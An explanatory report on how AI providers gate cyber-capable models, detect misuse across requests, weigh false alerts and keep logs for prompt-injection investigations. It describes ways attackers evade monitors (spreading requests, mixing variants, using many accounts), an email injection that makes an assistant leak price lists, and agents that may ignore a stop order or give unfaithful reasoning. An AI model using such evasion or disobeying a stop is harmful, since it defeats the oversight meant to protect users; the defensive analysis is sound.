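Anthropic lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. This favors defenders, who normally have the source code of their own products, over attackers, who often don't. The rule is sensible on average, but it wrongly blocks a hospital that wants to check a program it bought without the source code.

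A developer can also offer one function of a model instead of the whole model. For example, all of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, to scan their code and suggest repairs for a person to review.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. Its Daybreak programme has two levels of approval, called Blue and Red, which OpenAI describes as follows:

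| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for workspaces that also have Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

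Approval takes effect only after an administrator grants access and someone switches Daybreak on for a request, so an approved company's ordinary work can continue under standard safeguards. Even with Red, the model still refuses some requests.

### Who is left out, and who decides

Individuals can apply for Blue, but OpenAI reserves Red for businesses and other organisations. Approved companies can't pass their access on to customers. A security tester may use Daybreak on a client's system with the client's explicit permission, but may not build it into a service that the client uses directly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open only to customers on paid plans and has had three levels of access since October.

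The first restricted releases were much narrower. In April, about 40 organisations were getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later extended the programme to around 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. For further expansion, it planned to prioritise providers of essential infrastructure, safety testers and maintainers of critical open-source software.

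This order makes sense if the aim is to repair the most important software before attackers get equally capable models. But a small clinic or an independent researcher may have to wait, even though their systems may be easier to break into than a large bank's. An outsider who finds flaws in other people's products may also struggle to prove they are authorised to test them.

The companies mostly decide who gets access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, and it warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access. But because the companies are judging their own customers, they have a commercial reason to approve large ones.

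Governments can overrule developers' decisions about who gets access. The US export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic had won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5, and the company restored it first for a set of US organisations. Nationality is a crude test for access because it excludes legitimate foreign users, such as a hospital's security team in France, without excluding American criminals.

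### Patterns across requests

Many attacks look harmless if each request is examined alone. The weapons unit in Yemen spread its work over separate conversations, and someone searching for an adversarial example may send a thousand pictures of the same stop sign. A provider can find such patterns only by comparing requests.

OWASP suggests looking for long runs of nearly identical inputs, especially if the model's confidence in one label keeps rising. Inputs that cover every possible case evenly may indicate an attempt to copy the model. A simpler warning sign is one account sending far more requests than usual.

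Attackers can hide a search among unrelated requests. Suppose someone mixes 100 versions of one image with 900 other images in random order. Only about one version in ten will directly follow another, so a detector that compares neighbouring requests will find few matches. Comparing every pair will reveal the group of 100 similar images, but requires about 500,000 comparisons for this account alone.

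Honest users can produce the same usage patterns as attackers, for instance when a researcher sends hundreds of small variations on one question. An attacker with many accounts can make each one look ordinary, unless the provider links them through something they share, such as a payment card or a network address.

### Why most alerts are false

As with detectors of altered images, false alerts outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, even if the detector wrongly flags far fewer honest requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

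| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 honest requests | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 alerts, or about 9%, are real. As a formula, the share of real alerts is

s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π)),

where π is the share of requests that are malicious, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest requests it wrongly flags. Raising s to a perfect 100% would barely help, since 100 of 1,100 alerts is still about 9%. Cutting f to 0.01% would raise the share to nearly half.

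If a person needs five minutes per alert, checking all 1,095 takes 91 hours. A second automatic check can reduce that. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones. About 86 real alerts and 50 false ones remain, so 63% are real, and a person can review them all in about 11 hours. However, the service now misses 14 or 15 malicious requests instead of 5. The second check can be slow and expensive because it runs on only about one request in a thousand. Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse use this two-stage design.

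The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both flag text containing the word "exploit", the second might confirm half of the false alerts, and only 15% of the remaining alerts would be real.

Evidence about the whole account can help even more. Suppose the 100 malicious requests come from five accounts that send 20 each, and the honest requests come from about 50,000 accounts that also send 20 each. The provider investigates only accounts with at least three flagged requests. If false alerts are independent, the chance that any honest account reaches three is about 6%. The five malicious accounts average 19 flags each, so almost every account the provider investigates belongs to an attacker.

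False alerts aren't independent in practice, because some people's everyday work looks suspicious. If 50 of the honest accounts belong to security specialists, and the detector flags 10% of their requests, about 16 of them will also reach three alerts. Only about a quarter of the accounts under investigation would then be malicious. Identity checks help because the provider can apply a different threshold to specialists it has verified. An attacker who sends the 100 requests from 100 accounts would avoid this rule.

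The right response to an alert depends on how reliable the alerts are. When 9% of alerts are real, closing every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers. Sending the flagged requests to a weaker model does those customers less harm. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 did this in fewer than 5% of sessions at its launch, and acknowledged that some of the requests sent to the weaker model were harmless.

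### What logs have to hold

Alerts tell an operator that something may be wrong, but finding out what happened takes detailed records. Take the sales manager whose assistant read an attacker's email and sent out her company's price lists. OWASP's recommendations for logs would let investigators answer these questions:

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Which text contained the instruction? | An identifier and a hash for each passage that entered the context window |
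| Who put the text there? | Every document added or changed, with the account and the time |
| What did the assistant do? | Every tool call, its details, and whether a rule or a person approved it |
| On whose behalf did it act? | The user, the agent and the session |
| Could the attack come back? | Every note written to the assistant's memory |
| Can engineers repeat it? | The versions of the model and system prompt, and the settings |

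A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. OWASP prefers logging hashes of retrieved passages to logging full copies, because a log full of confidential text is itself worth stealing. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of an email is the one the assistant read, but it can't restore a deleted email.

The agent must not be able to edit its own log. Investigators should be careful with any reasoning the model wrote down, because it may not describe how the model reached its decision. The tool calls are better evidence of what the model did.

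During an attack, the operator should cut off the agent's credentials and tools from outside the agent, since an agent under an attacker's influence may not obey an instruction to stop. The operator then has to stop logs from being deleted automatically, remove the planted text, and clean the agent's memory if it has one.

### Thirty days of other people's conversations

Detailed records make conversations less private. Many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. The provider can then check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones.

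In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, and that stolen logins are hard to detect without monitoring. Customers generally understood the security benefit, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models under this requirement.

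Anthropic lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses the records automatically and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. This suits a bank that wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login. It is less suited to detecting attacks by the customer, because the customer receives the alerts.

The system was not ready for everyone when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to its *Covered Models*. For these customers, the filters on single requests still run, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the monitoring over time that it described as necessary.

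OpenAI is testing a different method, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A signal with less information protects customers' privacy better but makes it harder for OpenAI to tell false alerts from real ones.

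Thirty days is also short for an investigation. If an attacker plants an instruction in an assistant's memory in March and it first causes damage in June, the provider will normally have deleted the March conversation. An operator that needs to trace such attacks has to keep its own logs for longer.

### Legal duties

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err and against attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but the wording about inputs could well cover it.

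These requirements don't apply yet. They were postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Other duties already apply:

| Law | Who has to comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that handle personal data in the EU | Protect the data, and report most breaches to the authorities within 72 hours |
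| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Manage risks from technology suppliers, and report major incidents |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Protect the model adequately, and report serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most capable models | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |

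The California law covers only very serious events, so a planted email that steals one company's price lists would not normally count.

OWASP cites Article 12 of the AI Act as a reason to keep records for several years. That article requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the Act generally requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. Other laws can require longer. The General Data Protection Regulation, however, forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose it is used for requires. An operator therefore has to decide which records an investigation would need and delete the rest on schedule.

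An ordinary office assistant usually isn't a high-risk system, so the postponed requirements won't cover it even after they take effect. Data protection rules already apply if an attacker uses an injection to steal customers' addresses, but if the attacker steals only price lists, the company may have to rely on its contracts and general business law.
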